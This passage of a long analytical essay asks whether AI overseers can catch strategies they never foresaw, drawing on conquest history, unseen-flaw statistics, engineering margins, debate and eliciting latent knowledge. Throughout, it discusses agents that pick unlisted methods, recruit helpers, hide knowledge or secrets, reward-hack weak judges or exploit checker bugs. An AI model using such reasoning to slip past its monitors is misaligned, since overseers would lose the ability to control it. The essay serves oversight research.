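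Disease is a serious problem for the analogy, because it wasn't part of anyone's plan. The Spaniards didn't know how smallpox spread and were just less vulnerable to it. Kokotajlo's third example avoids this problem. Between 1507 and 1515, Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, among peoples who had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. But taking ports and trade routes is much less than conquering an empire.

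The Spaniards' need for allies weakens Kokotajlo's argument less than it first seems to. They could not have won alone, but their small group obtained an army by persuading other people to fight. An agent with few resources of its own might do the same, so overseers who limit its equipment also have to consider who might help it.

Pizarro also had a private fact, which was that Cortés had taken the Aztec ruler prisoner in his own capital. Atahualpa had almost certainly never heard of Mexico, but he knew the Spaniards had come, and his envoys had visited them and seen their horses. He still went to meet them with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed, while his army waited nearby. The Spaniards ambushed the procession and seized him.

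The trick worked because the Inca state depended heavily on one man, and Pizarro could hardly have used it again on people who had seen it. When the Incas rebelled in 1536, they destroyed several Spanish columns by trapping them in mountain ravines, where horses were little use. But by then the Spaniards had reinforcements and local allies, and they held on to the country. A surprise that works only once can still be very useful to an agent if it gives the agent time to gather other advantages.

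## Estimating what is missing from a list of dangers

Atahualpa could not have estimated how many tricks like Pizarro's he had never heard of. Overseers who suspect their list of dangers is incomplete have a similar problem, but statisticians have found that a list can contain clues about what is missing from it. Their methods work well for beetle species and fairly well for software flaws, but much less well when someone chooses among the dangers.

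### Things seen only once

Ecologists once collected 129,494 insects, spiders and other arthropods from just under half a hectare of tropical rainforest and sorted them into 6,144 species. This took 66 person-years, and they could still have missed some. The number of rare species in the sample is the best clue to how many they missed. If many species turned up only once, there are probably others that didn't turn up at all, but if nearly every species turned up hundreds of times, there are probably few left to find. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, applies this reasoning to computer programs, treating each test as a captured animal and each kind of behaviour as a species.

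Suppose a tester feeds 1,000 random files to a program and 40 of them make it crash. The crashes come from 12 different flaws. Three flaws cause 28 of the crashes, three more cause two each, and six cause one each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next file will reveal a new flaw is the number of flaws seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. Here that is 6/1,000, or 0.6 per cent.

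This works because any of the 1,000 files could equally have come last. A file in that position would have revealed a new flaw only if its flaw appeared nowhere else in the sample, which is true of six of the 1,000 files. The next file is drawn in the same way, so its chance of revealing a new flaw should also be about six in 1,000. According to *STADS* (2018), the statistician I. J. Good credited the method to Alan Turing, who developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

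A related formula estimates the total number of flaws. It takes the number found so far and adds the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. Here that is 12 + 36/6 = 18, so about six flaws remain to be found. If the tester tries another 1,000 files, they should expect to find about four of these, and the chance of finding a new flaw on the next file will fall to about 0.2 per cent.

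Böhme describes a company whose testing tool helped certify medical devices. The certification rules didn't specify how much testing was enough, so the company's researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience. With Good–Turing, they could have estimated an upper limit on the chance that the next test would expose an error, even if no test had exposed one. If a million tests produced 20 kinds of behaviour that appeared only once, that chance is at most about 20 in a million.

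That figure covers only what the tests can reach and the tester can recognise. If an Android app fails only when the phone's battery is low, a tool that can't change the battery level will never trigger the failure, however many files it tries. A tool that detects only crashes will also miss a flaw that gives a stranger an administrator's powers without crashing the app.

### Two people searching the same program

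Capture–recapture is another method from ecology. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later count how many fish in a second catch have marks. Two reviewers can apply the same method to software by searching a program separately and comparing their results.

Suppose Ann finds 20 flaws and Ben finds 15, and 10 of the flaws are on both lists. Ben found half of the flaws Ann found, so he probably finds about half of all flaws. Since he found 15, there should be about 30. Together they have found 25, so about five are still unfound. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the number of flaws on both lists.

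This estimate assumes that when one reviewer finds a flaw, the other is no more likely to find it. In practice some flaws are easier to find than others, and both reviewers tend to find the easy ones. Suppose a program has 30 easy flaws, which each reviewer finds 90 per cent of the time, and 30 hard ones, which each finds 10 per cent of the time. On average each reviewer finds 30 flaws, and about 25 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 36. The reviewers have found 35, so they conclude that one is left, when there are about 25.

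AI reviewers have the same problem. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small AI models on 95 flaws that an AI system had already found in real software. Each model searched the relevant files four times. When the models also had a short briefing on the code, all ten found 21 of the flaws, and none found 11 others. Most of the easy flaws were in web applications, and nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C programs. Two of these models could agree almost perfectly about a web application, but users would learn very little from that agreement about what both had missed in a C program.

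Using different models as reviewers helps somewhat. Four searches by the best model found 65 of the 95 flaws, while one search by each of the four leading models found 68 on average. But the test can't include flaws that every AI system misses, because it counts a flaw only if an AI system found it.

### How often hunters find the same flaw

Governments have a practical reason to care about overlap. An intelligence agency that discovers a zero-day can keep it secret and use it for spying, or report it so the software's owner can fix it. Keeping it secret is more dangerous if an enemy is likely to find it too.

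For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-days and the code for exploiting them, covering 2002 to 2016. Outsiders discovered and published about 5.8 per cent of the flaws in a typical year, less than 1 per cent over 90 days, and 40 per cent over the full 14 years. On average, a flaw stayed useful for 6.9 years after its discovery.

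In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) got higher figures when they used public records to count how often two separate parties had reported the same serious flaw. The rate was 12.7 per cent across 2,679 flaws. It was 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android phones. For OpenSSL, an encryption library, it was only 3.5 per cent, based on 57 flaws.

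These figures are corrected; the first version of the paper reported 15 to 20 per cent for Android and the two browsers, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) soon acknowledged two mistakes. One was trusting Chrome's own labels for duplicate reports, which included some that Google's testing system had generated automatically and some that one person had sent in twice.

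The two studies still disagree by a factor of two to four, mainly because they measured different things. RAND's collection held flaws that experts had chosen as useful for breaking into computers, and the researchers asked how many became public. Herr and colleagues looked at flaws reported to the software's owner and asked how many had a second reporter. People who find flaws for spies may use different methods and look in different places from those who report them.

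Both methods also miss cases. Few people bother to report a flaw once the owner has fixed it, so Herr and colleagues could count only duplicates that arrived before the fix. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for a little over two years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often flaws became public, whereas critics of government secrecy worry more about enemies who find the same flaws and keep them secret too. Nobody can count those cases from public records.

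One can also read RAND's result as a capture–recapture experiment. If outsiders find only about 6 per cent of a private collection in a year, they may be finding about 6 per cent of all flaws, which would leave some 16 undiscovered for each one they publish. But if outsiders and the collectors look for different kinds of flaw, the overlap will be small even when few flaws remain. Ablon and Bogart accept that their low figure could mean that flaws are either plentiful or very hard to find.

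AI may have made these figures out of date, because many people can now search with the same models. Recent tests measure only whether a model can find a known flaw again. In Simecek and colleagues' test, the best of the small models found about two-thirds of the flaws, but the researchers had told the models which files to search. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tried three models on six flaws connected with Anthropic's Mythos model. The best of them, GPT-5.5, found three, and succeeded in only five of its 18 attempts. The true rate of rediscovery is still hard to observe, because software maintainers also receive reports that outsiders can't see. For this reason, *MobileCybench* (2026), which reports new flaws in mobile apps, doesn't claim to have found any of them first.

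Similar AI agents are likely to find one another's secret flaws, but they will also miss the same ones, so a large overlap in what they find doesn't mean that little is left to find.

### An agent chooses from what is missing

All of these estimates treat discovery as roughly random sampling. This is reasonable for beetles, which don't deliberately evade the ecologist counting them. But an agent that wants to get around its overseers has a strong reason to pick a method that isn't on their list.

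Suppose an agent that manages a company's payments could steal from it in 100 ways. The company's auditors have listed 95 of them, and the most lucrative of those would bring in $1,000. Four of the five they missed would also bring in $1,000 at most, but the fifth would bring in $1 million. The list is 95 per cent complete by count, so if the agent picked a method at random, there would be a 95 per cent chance that the auditors had listed it. But an agent that knows all 100 methods and wants the most money will always pick the one that brings in $1 million. If the auditors add 5 per cent to their worst case to allow for what they have missed, they will estimate the largest possible theft at $1,050.

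Blocking the listed methods makes the company safer overall, but any theft that still happens will be by a method the auditors hadn't considered. Their record of past thefts will then be a poor guide to the next one.

A correct estimate can still mislead. Suppose only one file in a trillion triggers a flaw. A tester who tries a million random files will almost certainly miss it, and a Good–Turing estimate that the next random file is very unlikely to reveal anything new may be correct. But an attacker who reads the code and understands the flaw can write a file that triggers it. This is roughly how automated tests could run a faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the mistake, which an AI model later found.

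Böhme therefore limits the claim to attackers whose tools and resources are no better than the tester's. The estimate is still useful under that condition. An agent also has to find the missing option before it can choose it, and if it searches the way the testers do, it will tend to find what they found. But the five-step argument is about agents that know things their overseers don't, and they don't meet that condition.

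### What nuclear and space engineers allow for

For decades, engineers have had to make decisions despite incomplete lists of dangers. To estimate the risk from a nuclear reactor, analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, work out how each could lead to a damaged core, and add up the probabilities. NUREG-1855, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on uncertainty in these studies, separates doubts about the numbers and doubts about the models from "completeness uncertainty", which comes from dangers the study leaves out.

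Some of these omissions are deliberate. A study may cover a reactor at full power but not during refuelling, for example. Analysts can extend the study or show that even a pessimistic figure for the missing part wouldn't change the decision. For dangers that nobody has recognised, the guidance relies on safety margins and "defence in depth" rather than a formula. Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that no single failure is enough to cause a disaster.

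A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama showed the value of spare layers. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the insulation around some cables, and the fire disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment for one reactor. Operators kept the core covered with water by using other pumps, including one that normally served the control rods and had not been installed with such a fire in mind.

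Layers of protection are less effective against an agent than against accidents. If three barriers each fail one time in 100, independently, all three fail together only once in a million. A fire may damage more than one barrier by chance, but an agent can deliberately look for a single fact that defeats all three, such as a shared password.

Under NASA's safety guidance, designers should allow for "unknown and underappreciated" risks by leaving a margin between the risk they calculate and the highest risk allowed. If the limit is a 1 in 300 chance of losing the crew, and designers expect the true risk to be three times what they can calculate, the calculated risk must be 1 in 900 or lower.

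The history of the Space Shuttle suggests how large such a multiple might be. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA analysts later reassessed the programme using what they had learned since, and concluded that the early flights had carried a risk of about 1 in 10. That is ten times the engineers' figure and 10,000 times the managers'. By the last flights, after many repairs and changes, the calculated risk was about 1 in 90.

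The figure of 1 in 10 may be a little high. If it were right, there was only an 8 per cent chance that the first 24 flights would all come back safely, as they did. Over the whole programme NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which is only one and a half times the engineers' estimate. So the multiple depends heavily on whose estimate one starts with and how new the system is.

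These multiples also include dangers that NASA knew about but misjudged, along with those it missed entirely. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals whose failure destroyed Challenger, and foam had struck shuttles many times before a piece of it fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. NASA had considered both dangers and judged them acceptable, like the gambler who knows about 00 and wrongly rules it out. Including such misjudgements makes a margin based on flight history more useful to a designer but a poor measure of unknown unknowns alone. Each flight also taught NASA something about the shuttle's weaknesses, whereas an agent that was hiding its abilities would try to stop its overseers from learning about them.

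Margins are easier to set where engineers can also guarantee something. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. All five fields combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for the worst events. The researchers argue that AI needs both, but that guarantees are hard to give for systems whose inner workings nobody fully understands. They also found that published scenarios of AI harm mostly cover a single field, such as computer attacks or biological weapons, and rarely follow the whole chain from cause to damage.

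### When the safety argument is wrong

A very small calculated risk has a further weakness, because the calculation may contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set this out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

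Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster. Suppose also that careful experts make a serious mistake in 1 in 1,000 arguments of this kind, and that if this argument is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds a one in a million chance of disaster, which makes the total risk about 1,000 times what the physicists calculated. A more precise calculation would barely change that total, because almost all of it comes from the possibility that their argument is flawed.

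The correction matters much less for ordinary risks. If the physicists had calculated a risk of 1 in 100, the same doubt about their argument would barely change the total. A flawed argument may also have overstated the danger.

A second argument can help a great deal if it rests on different assumptions. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the total risk falls to about two in a billion. If the two arguments share an unnoticed assumption, the second adds very little. For example, two safety arguments for a program might use different mathematics but both assume that memory keeps its values, and Rowhammer would then defeat both.

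P(X|¬A), the risk if the argument fails, is the hardest number to estimate. The value of 1 in 1,000 in the example was made up. For a physics experiment, we can look at how often similar experiments have done harm. For an agent that may have found a way round its safeguards, the risk depends on what it could do next and what it wants. Readers of a safety case can use the formula to see which number is missing, though they can't get the number from it.

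### Stories for underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make the list of dangers from advanced AI longer and to put figures on the additions. They base it on an exercise that the US government already runs for terrorism insurance, in which the government sends insurers a detailed story about an attack that has never happened and asks what it would cost them. In one story, a car bomb with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium goes off at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest.

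Under the proposal, an agency would write stories like this about AI. People with experience of insuring against disasters would then estimate how likely the events in each story are and how much damage they would do. The agency would add these estimates to those for dangers that have already occurred, publish the result and write another story. It would stop when another round seemed likely to cost more than it was worth.

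Suppose a story describes an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and a cost of $100 billion. The event adds $100 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who doesn't take part might have, say, a 30 per cent chance of thinking of this danger anyway. On average, such analysts would count only $30 million of the $100 million.

Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write the stories and another to estimate their probabilities. A frightening story with many convincing details can seem more likely than it is, and this is hard for its author to notice. Underwriters who had no part in writing it can give it a probability close to zero. But they can't check their estimates against real losses, as they could with house fires, so they may have the same bias as the author.

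The method sorts dangers into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that "God alone knows". Each story moves a danger from the last group to the middle one, but the total leaves out the dangers that remain in the last group. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that people who have worked through many stories may become too confident that little is left. They also suggest that a misaligned AI might prefer harms that humans haven't imagined. They propose keeping some stories secret from such systems, which would make it harder for experts to share and criticise those stories.

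Several teams writing stories separately could roughly estimate how much they have missed. Suppose five teams write 20 stories each, and 40 of the 100 describe a danger that no other story mentions. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next story has about a 40 per cent chance of describing something new, so the teams should keep writing. If the figure fell to 2 per cent, they would have nearly exhausted what people like them can imagine. An agent that knows more about physics or computers than they do could still think of something else.

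### Keeping the allowance honest

A sceptic can object that the size of any allowance for unknown dangers is arbitrary. Someone who wants to ban an AI system can put the chance that it will do something terrible that nobody has thought of at 20 per cent, while someone who wants to sell it can put the chance at 0.001 per cent. Neither has to describe the danger, so it is hard to show that either is wrong. Reverse Bayesianism can't settle the argument, because it doesn't determine how much probability to give a new possibility.

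The objection holds for allowances that people choose after deciding what they want to do. Carpenter and colleagues give the extreme case, in which a regulator assigns an infinite loss to one imagined disaster. Any probability above zero would then justify a ban. The same reasoning could rule out the ban, since someone could imagine an infinite disaster that only the AI system would have prevented.

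An allowance based on a record of past surprises is harder to manipulate. Suppose a team of assessors has seen ten serious incidents with systems it had reviewed. Six had causes on the team's lists and four did not. The true risk has been ten-sixths of the listed risk, so when the team next calculates a listed risk of 3 per cent, it should report 5 per cent. If the following 20 incidents all have listed causes, the multiple falls to 30/26, and the same 3 per cent becomes about 3.5. The team has to publish its rule before it knows the result and count every incident, including those with listed causes. AI developers could include a record like this in their risk reports.

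Ten incidents is a very small sample, and a record of small accidents may be a poor guide to a capable agent's first deliberate attack. The team would have to give a range, perhaps from 3.5 to 15 per cent, and explain what would change it. Tests against agents at least as capable as the one under review would be better evidence than tests against weaker ones. The team should raise the allowance after a surprise in such a test and lower it after a long run of hard tests without one.

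The allowance for unknown dangers also has to apply to every option. If a hospital rejects an AI system for reading scans because of unknown dangers, it should consider that its present methods may have them too. It can fairly give the new system a larger allowance, because doctors have used the old methods for years and the worst surprises have probably already happened. This reason is based on experience, so the hospital can state it and others can check it.

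When people cannot agree on the probability of a loss, limiting its possible size can make the disagreement less important. If an agent controls an account with $10,000 in it and has no other way to do harm, the expected loss is $900 higher at a 10 per cent chance of losing everything than at a 1 per cent chance. For an account with $1 billion, it is $90 million higher.

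## Checking plans that overseers do not understand

An overseer who can't list every danger may still be able to check the one plan an agent proposes. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anyone can try a combination on a safe, even one they could never have guessed. The fourth premise of the five-step argument, that overseers would not recognise the agent's plan in time, is false wherever they have a check like this. But the most reliable checks work only on exact claims, and "this plan is safe" is rarely exact.

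### A proof that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Someone reading a line a second without stopping would need more than six months to finish it. Yet volunteers certified it as correct within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

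This was possible partly because the hypothesis is short and exact. The zeta function turns one complex number into another, and under the hypothesis, any input that gives zero is either a negative even integer or has a real part of exactly 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe adding a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, well before anyone had a proof. The statement takes up one line, while the exported proof fills 61.6 gigabytes. Experts had examined that line carefully, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

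The other reason is that the checker is simple. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The reason for taking the step plays no part in the check. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written checker took 28 minutes to check the whole proof on a large computer, and another took just over three.

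Checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that could have let the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, 2026). In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that some people wondered whether an AI system might exploit one instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen a system do this without being told to, but wrote a new checker anyway. It comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement, assuming standard set theory. It was also the faster of the two checkers that Sutherland timed.

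People who check proofs this way don't have to trust the author. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive and recommends its strictest checks for both.

A weaker party can sometimes be almost certain that something works without being able to follow it. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted to presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

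### Why "this plan is safe" is different

Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody meant to prove. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians only had to study one line and the definitions behind it. To get a similar proof that a plan is safe, overseers would have to describe every part of the world that the plan could affect and every outcome they want to avoid. They can't include facts they have never thought of, and unlike the developers of seL4, who knew that their proofs left out timing, they may not know what is missing.

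Suppose an agent gives the medieval householder a machine-checked proof that an air conditioner will cool the house. The proof has to start from some laws of physics, such as the rule that a gas gets hotter when a pump squeezes it. The householder can't follow the proof, but can test that rule with a pump. The proof is a great help because it replaces a baffling drawing with a short list of facts to test.

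But the householder also wants to know whether the machine is safe. Some early refrigerators used methyl chloride, a poisonous gas that killed people when it leaked. The proof about cooling would still hold for a machine that used methyl chloride. A householder who had never heard of poisonous refrigerants wouldn't think to ask for a proof about leaks.

Overseers can do better by asking for a narrower guarantee, such as "this program can't send anything over the network". Like a limit on an agent's materials, this guarantee covers plans nobody has imagined, but only if the overseers know every way a message could get out.

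### Testing an expert by asking questions

An expert can convince someone who knows less by answering their questions instead of writing out a proof. In 1985 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof, in which a weak "verifier" questions a powerful "prover" and uses random choices to catch lies.

Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He shows his friend one in each hand, puts them behind his back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then he shows them again and asks his friend whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and would have about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the man can be confident that the balls differ, though he still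 can't see the difference.

Two error rates measure how good such a test is. The completeness error is the chance that the verifier rejects a true claim from an honest prover, which is zero here. The soundness error is the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim from a dishonest prover, which is about one in a million here. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) applies both measures to AI oversight.

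In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other researchers' work, proved that interactive proofs exist for every question a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is which player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A prover with unlimited computing power could therefore convince a beginner with an ordinary computer that White has a forced win, even if the beginner understood none of the moves.

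The beginner would still need the exact rules of the game. Similarly, the colour-blind man learns that the balls differ, but not whether the difference matters. If the green paint were poisonous, repeating the test would not reveal it.

### Debate between AI systems

Most questions that overseers care about have no exact rules. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate to extend interactive proofs to these questions. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. The hope is that a system that lies will lose because its opponent can point out the lie.

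Adding up a long list shows how this could save the judge work. Suppose one debater gives a false total for a million numbers. The judge asks that debater for the totals of the two halves. If these don't add up to the first figure, the lie is obvious. If they do, at least one of the half-totals must be false, and the other debater points to a false one. The same process then repeats on that half. After 20 rounds a single number is left, which the judge can look up, having done 20 additions instead of a million. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves a more general result, that a judge can decide even complex questions by inspecting very little of a debate.

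The method works only if the honest debater can find the false half. In the "obfuscated arguments" problem, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard steps. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the faulty step. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the judge checks ten at random, the judge has a 99 per cent chance of missing the error.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution. The opponent gives each step a probability of being true and no longer has to find the flaw. The first debater must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. An honest opponent can win against any false argument. True arguments can win only if they are "stable", which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. Overseers may reject good plans whose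 arguments aren't stable, but this is usually better than accepting bad plans.

Even a perfect debate depends on human judgement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats that judgement as an "oracle", a source of yes-or-no answers that the debaters and judge can consult, and looks for ways to consult it as few times as possible. This makes good use of what people know but doesn't correct their mistakes. If the people who supply the answers are sure that a loop of pipe can't cool a house, the debate may reach the wrong conclusion, however few answers it needs.

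### What happens when the judge lacks a fact

A debate may reveal a fact that the overseer lacks, provided one debater can win by mentioning it. For example, if one debater tells the prison governor that the laundry is secure, the other can mention the forgotten drain, and the governor can send someone to look.

Researchers have tested something similar by letting debaters read a story that the judge can't see. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, human judges answered 88 per cent of questions correctly after a debate, against a baseline of 60 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety via Debate*. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an earlier experiment, judges with a single adviser often went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the adviser's opponent has a reason to bring that evidence up.

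These results are encouraging because the judges lacked information but not ability. But the judges knew that a story existed and which question it answered, and a program showed them which quotations were genuine. The governor can similarly look for a drain, but the medieval householder has no such way to check a debater's claims about gases.

Debate helps less when the judge already has all the information. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), strong AI models solved programming problems and visual puzzles, and weaker models judged the solutions. Some judges heard only the solver's defence, while others also heard a critic. Adding the critic raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right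 answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Further rounds of argument after the first criticism had no measurable effect.

Human judges don't always benefit much either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on ten unfamiliar technologies, such as "mirror life". Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a clear improvement but not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People who heard a single adviser instead of a debate didn't improve. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised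 accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

Weaker AI models gave mixed results as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though chance could explain that fall.

Developers could also use debate to train models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its solutions. The model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers added a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6 and then held steady. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 per cent. The judge could solve only about 67 per cent of the problems itself, so it helped train a model that was more accurate than it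 was.

Without a word limit, however, the critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge gave too much weight to length. The researchers therefore limited them to 150 words. Such a limit could also stop an honest critic from explaining an unfamiliar fact.

A critic can reveal a fact the agent is hiding only if it knows that fact. A copy of the agent would probably know it, but might have the same reasons to keep quiet. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, also argues that debate's advantage over ordinary AI feedback comes from differences in what the debaters know, and disappears when they have the same training data. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can pursue a hidden aim without lying or breaking the rules.

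### The diamond in the vault

Overseers would need none of this if they could ask the agent what it knows and rely on the answer. In a 2021 report, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the problem of getting such answers "eliciting latent knowledge". Latent knowledge is what a system has worked out but doesn't reveal in its normal output.

Their main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by operating doors, locks and robot arms. The system can predict what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions. Its overseers watch the predicted video and approve a plan if the diamond is still there at the end. But a thief could take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of it. To predict that video correctly, the system may have to work out that the diamond is gone, but the overseers would still see a diamond in the video.

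Overseers could train the system to answer the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?" by rewarding correct answers in cases where they know the truth. The system could earn that reward either by reporting what it has worked out about the diamond or by predicting what a person watching the video would believe. The two methods give different answers only when something has fooled the person.

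Training may even favour a system that predicts what people believe over one that reports the truth. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and a screen fools them in 20. The truthful system agrees with their labels 99.8 per cent of the time, while the system that predicts their beliefs always agrees and so gets a slightly higher reward.

More examples don't help if people label them the same way. Extra cameras do, though a cleverer thief could fool those too. Christiano and colleagues considered a series of better solutions and described how each could fail. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so these possible failures don't show that real systems will learn to tell people what those people already believe.

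A solution would be very valuable because the overseers wouldn't need to have thought of the thief's trick. They could ask "Is the diamond still in the vault?" without knowing that a thief might use a screen. They could also ask a broader question, such as "Would we object to this plan if we knew what you know?" If the answer were reliable, they could reject a harmful plan without understanding it, and the fourth premise would be false.

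### Models with a planted secret

Researchers can test ways of getting knowledge out of a model if they first give it a secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while refusing to reveal it:

- One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never said it.
- Another followed coded instructions in its prompt, such as to reply in three sentences, but wouldn't disclose them.
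- A third gave advice that suited a user of a particular gender, but denied knowing the user's gender.

A smaller AI model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret. The best methods took advantage of these models' tendency to continue any text they are given. For example, the researchers began the reply of the model with the secret by writing "My secret is:" and let it finish the sentence. They also had it write the user's side of the conversation, where it was less likely to keep the secret.

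Other methods looked inside the model. One read off the words that the model was closest to producing partway through its computation. In one selected example, these words indicated a woman while the model's output said that it did not know the user's gender. Such methods helped the auditor consistently, though less than the best of the other methods. They assume, reasonably, that a model must represent a fact somewhere to act on it, which should also hold for facts that no human knows.

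However, the auditors had an easier task than someone looking for an unknown unknown. They knew what kind of secret to look for, and for the user's gender they had only two answers to choose from. People also already had words for the secrets. If a model had discovered an unfamiliar physical effect, the nearest human words might be misleading, much as "refrigerant pressure" would make little sense to a medieval reader. And a short course of training had taught these models to keep their secrets, so they may have been easier to expose than a system that had developed its own reasons to hide something.

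Researchers also need a way to tell whether they have succeeded. Cywiński and colleagues could compare each guess with the secret they had planted. But if the same methods drew 1,000 surprising statements from a model, and ten were true and previously unknown, researchers could not identify those ten from the statements alone. The researchers who taught AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters had an easier task, because chess programs could test the ideas.

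A closer test would use facts that the overseers don't know but other people do. In "sandwiching" experiments, people without expertise use an AI model to try to match experts, who can judge the result. This tests whether overseers can get useful answers that they couldn't have checked themselves. But the experts' facts are mostly in books, so the model has probably learned them in terms people use. Succeeding with those facts wouldn't guarantee that overseers could succeed with something the model had worked out by itself.

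Overseers can use experiments to check some facts that no human knows, as the householder can with the pump. But the householder can test only what the agent has mentioned, and an agent that wanted to hide the poisonous refrigerant could answer every question about pressure truthfully.

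## Safety assessments of current AI systems

AI developers have started to publish estimates of how much harm their own systems could do. Anyone making such an estimate has to decide how to treat dangers they haven't identified, so these documents are a good test of the fifth step of the argument, that an assessment which stops at foreseeable strategies understates what an agent can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed. Its 186 pages cover the company's AI models as of 15 July, including "Model 2", which Anthropic uses only internally.

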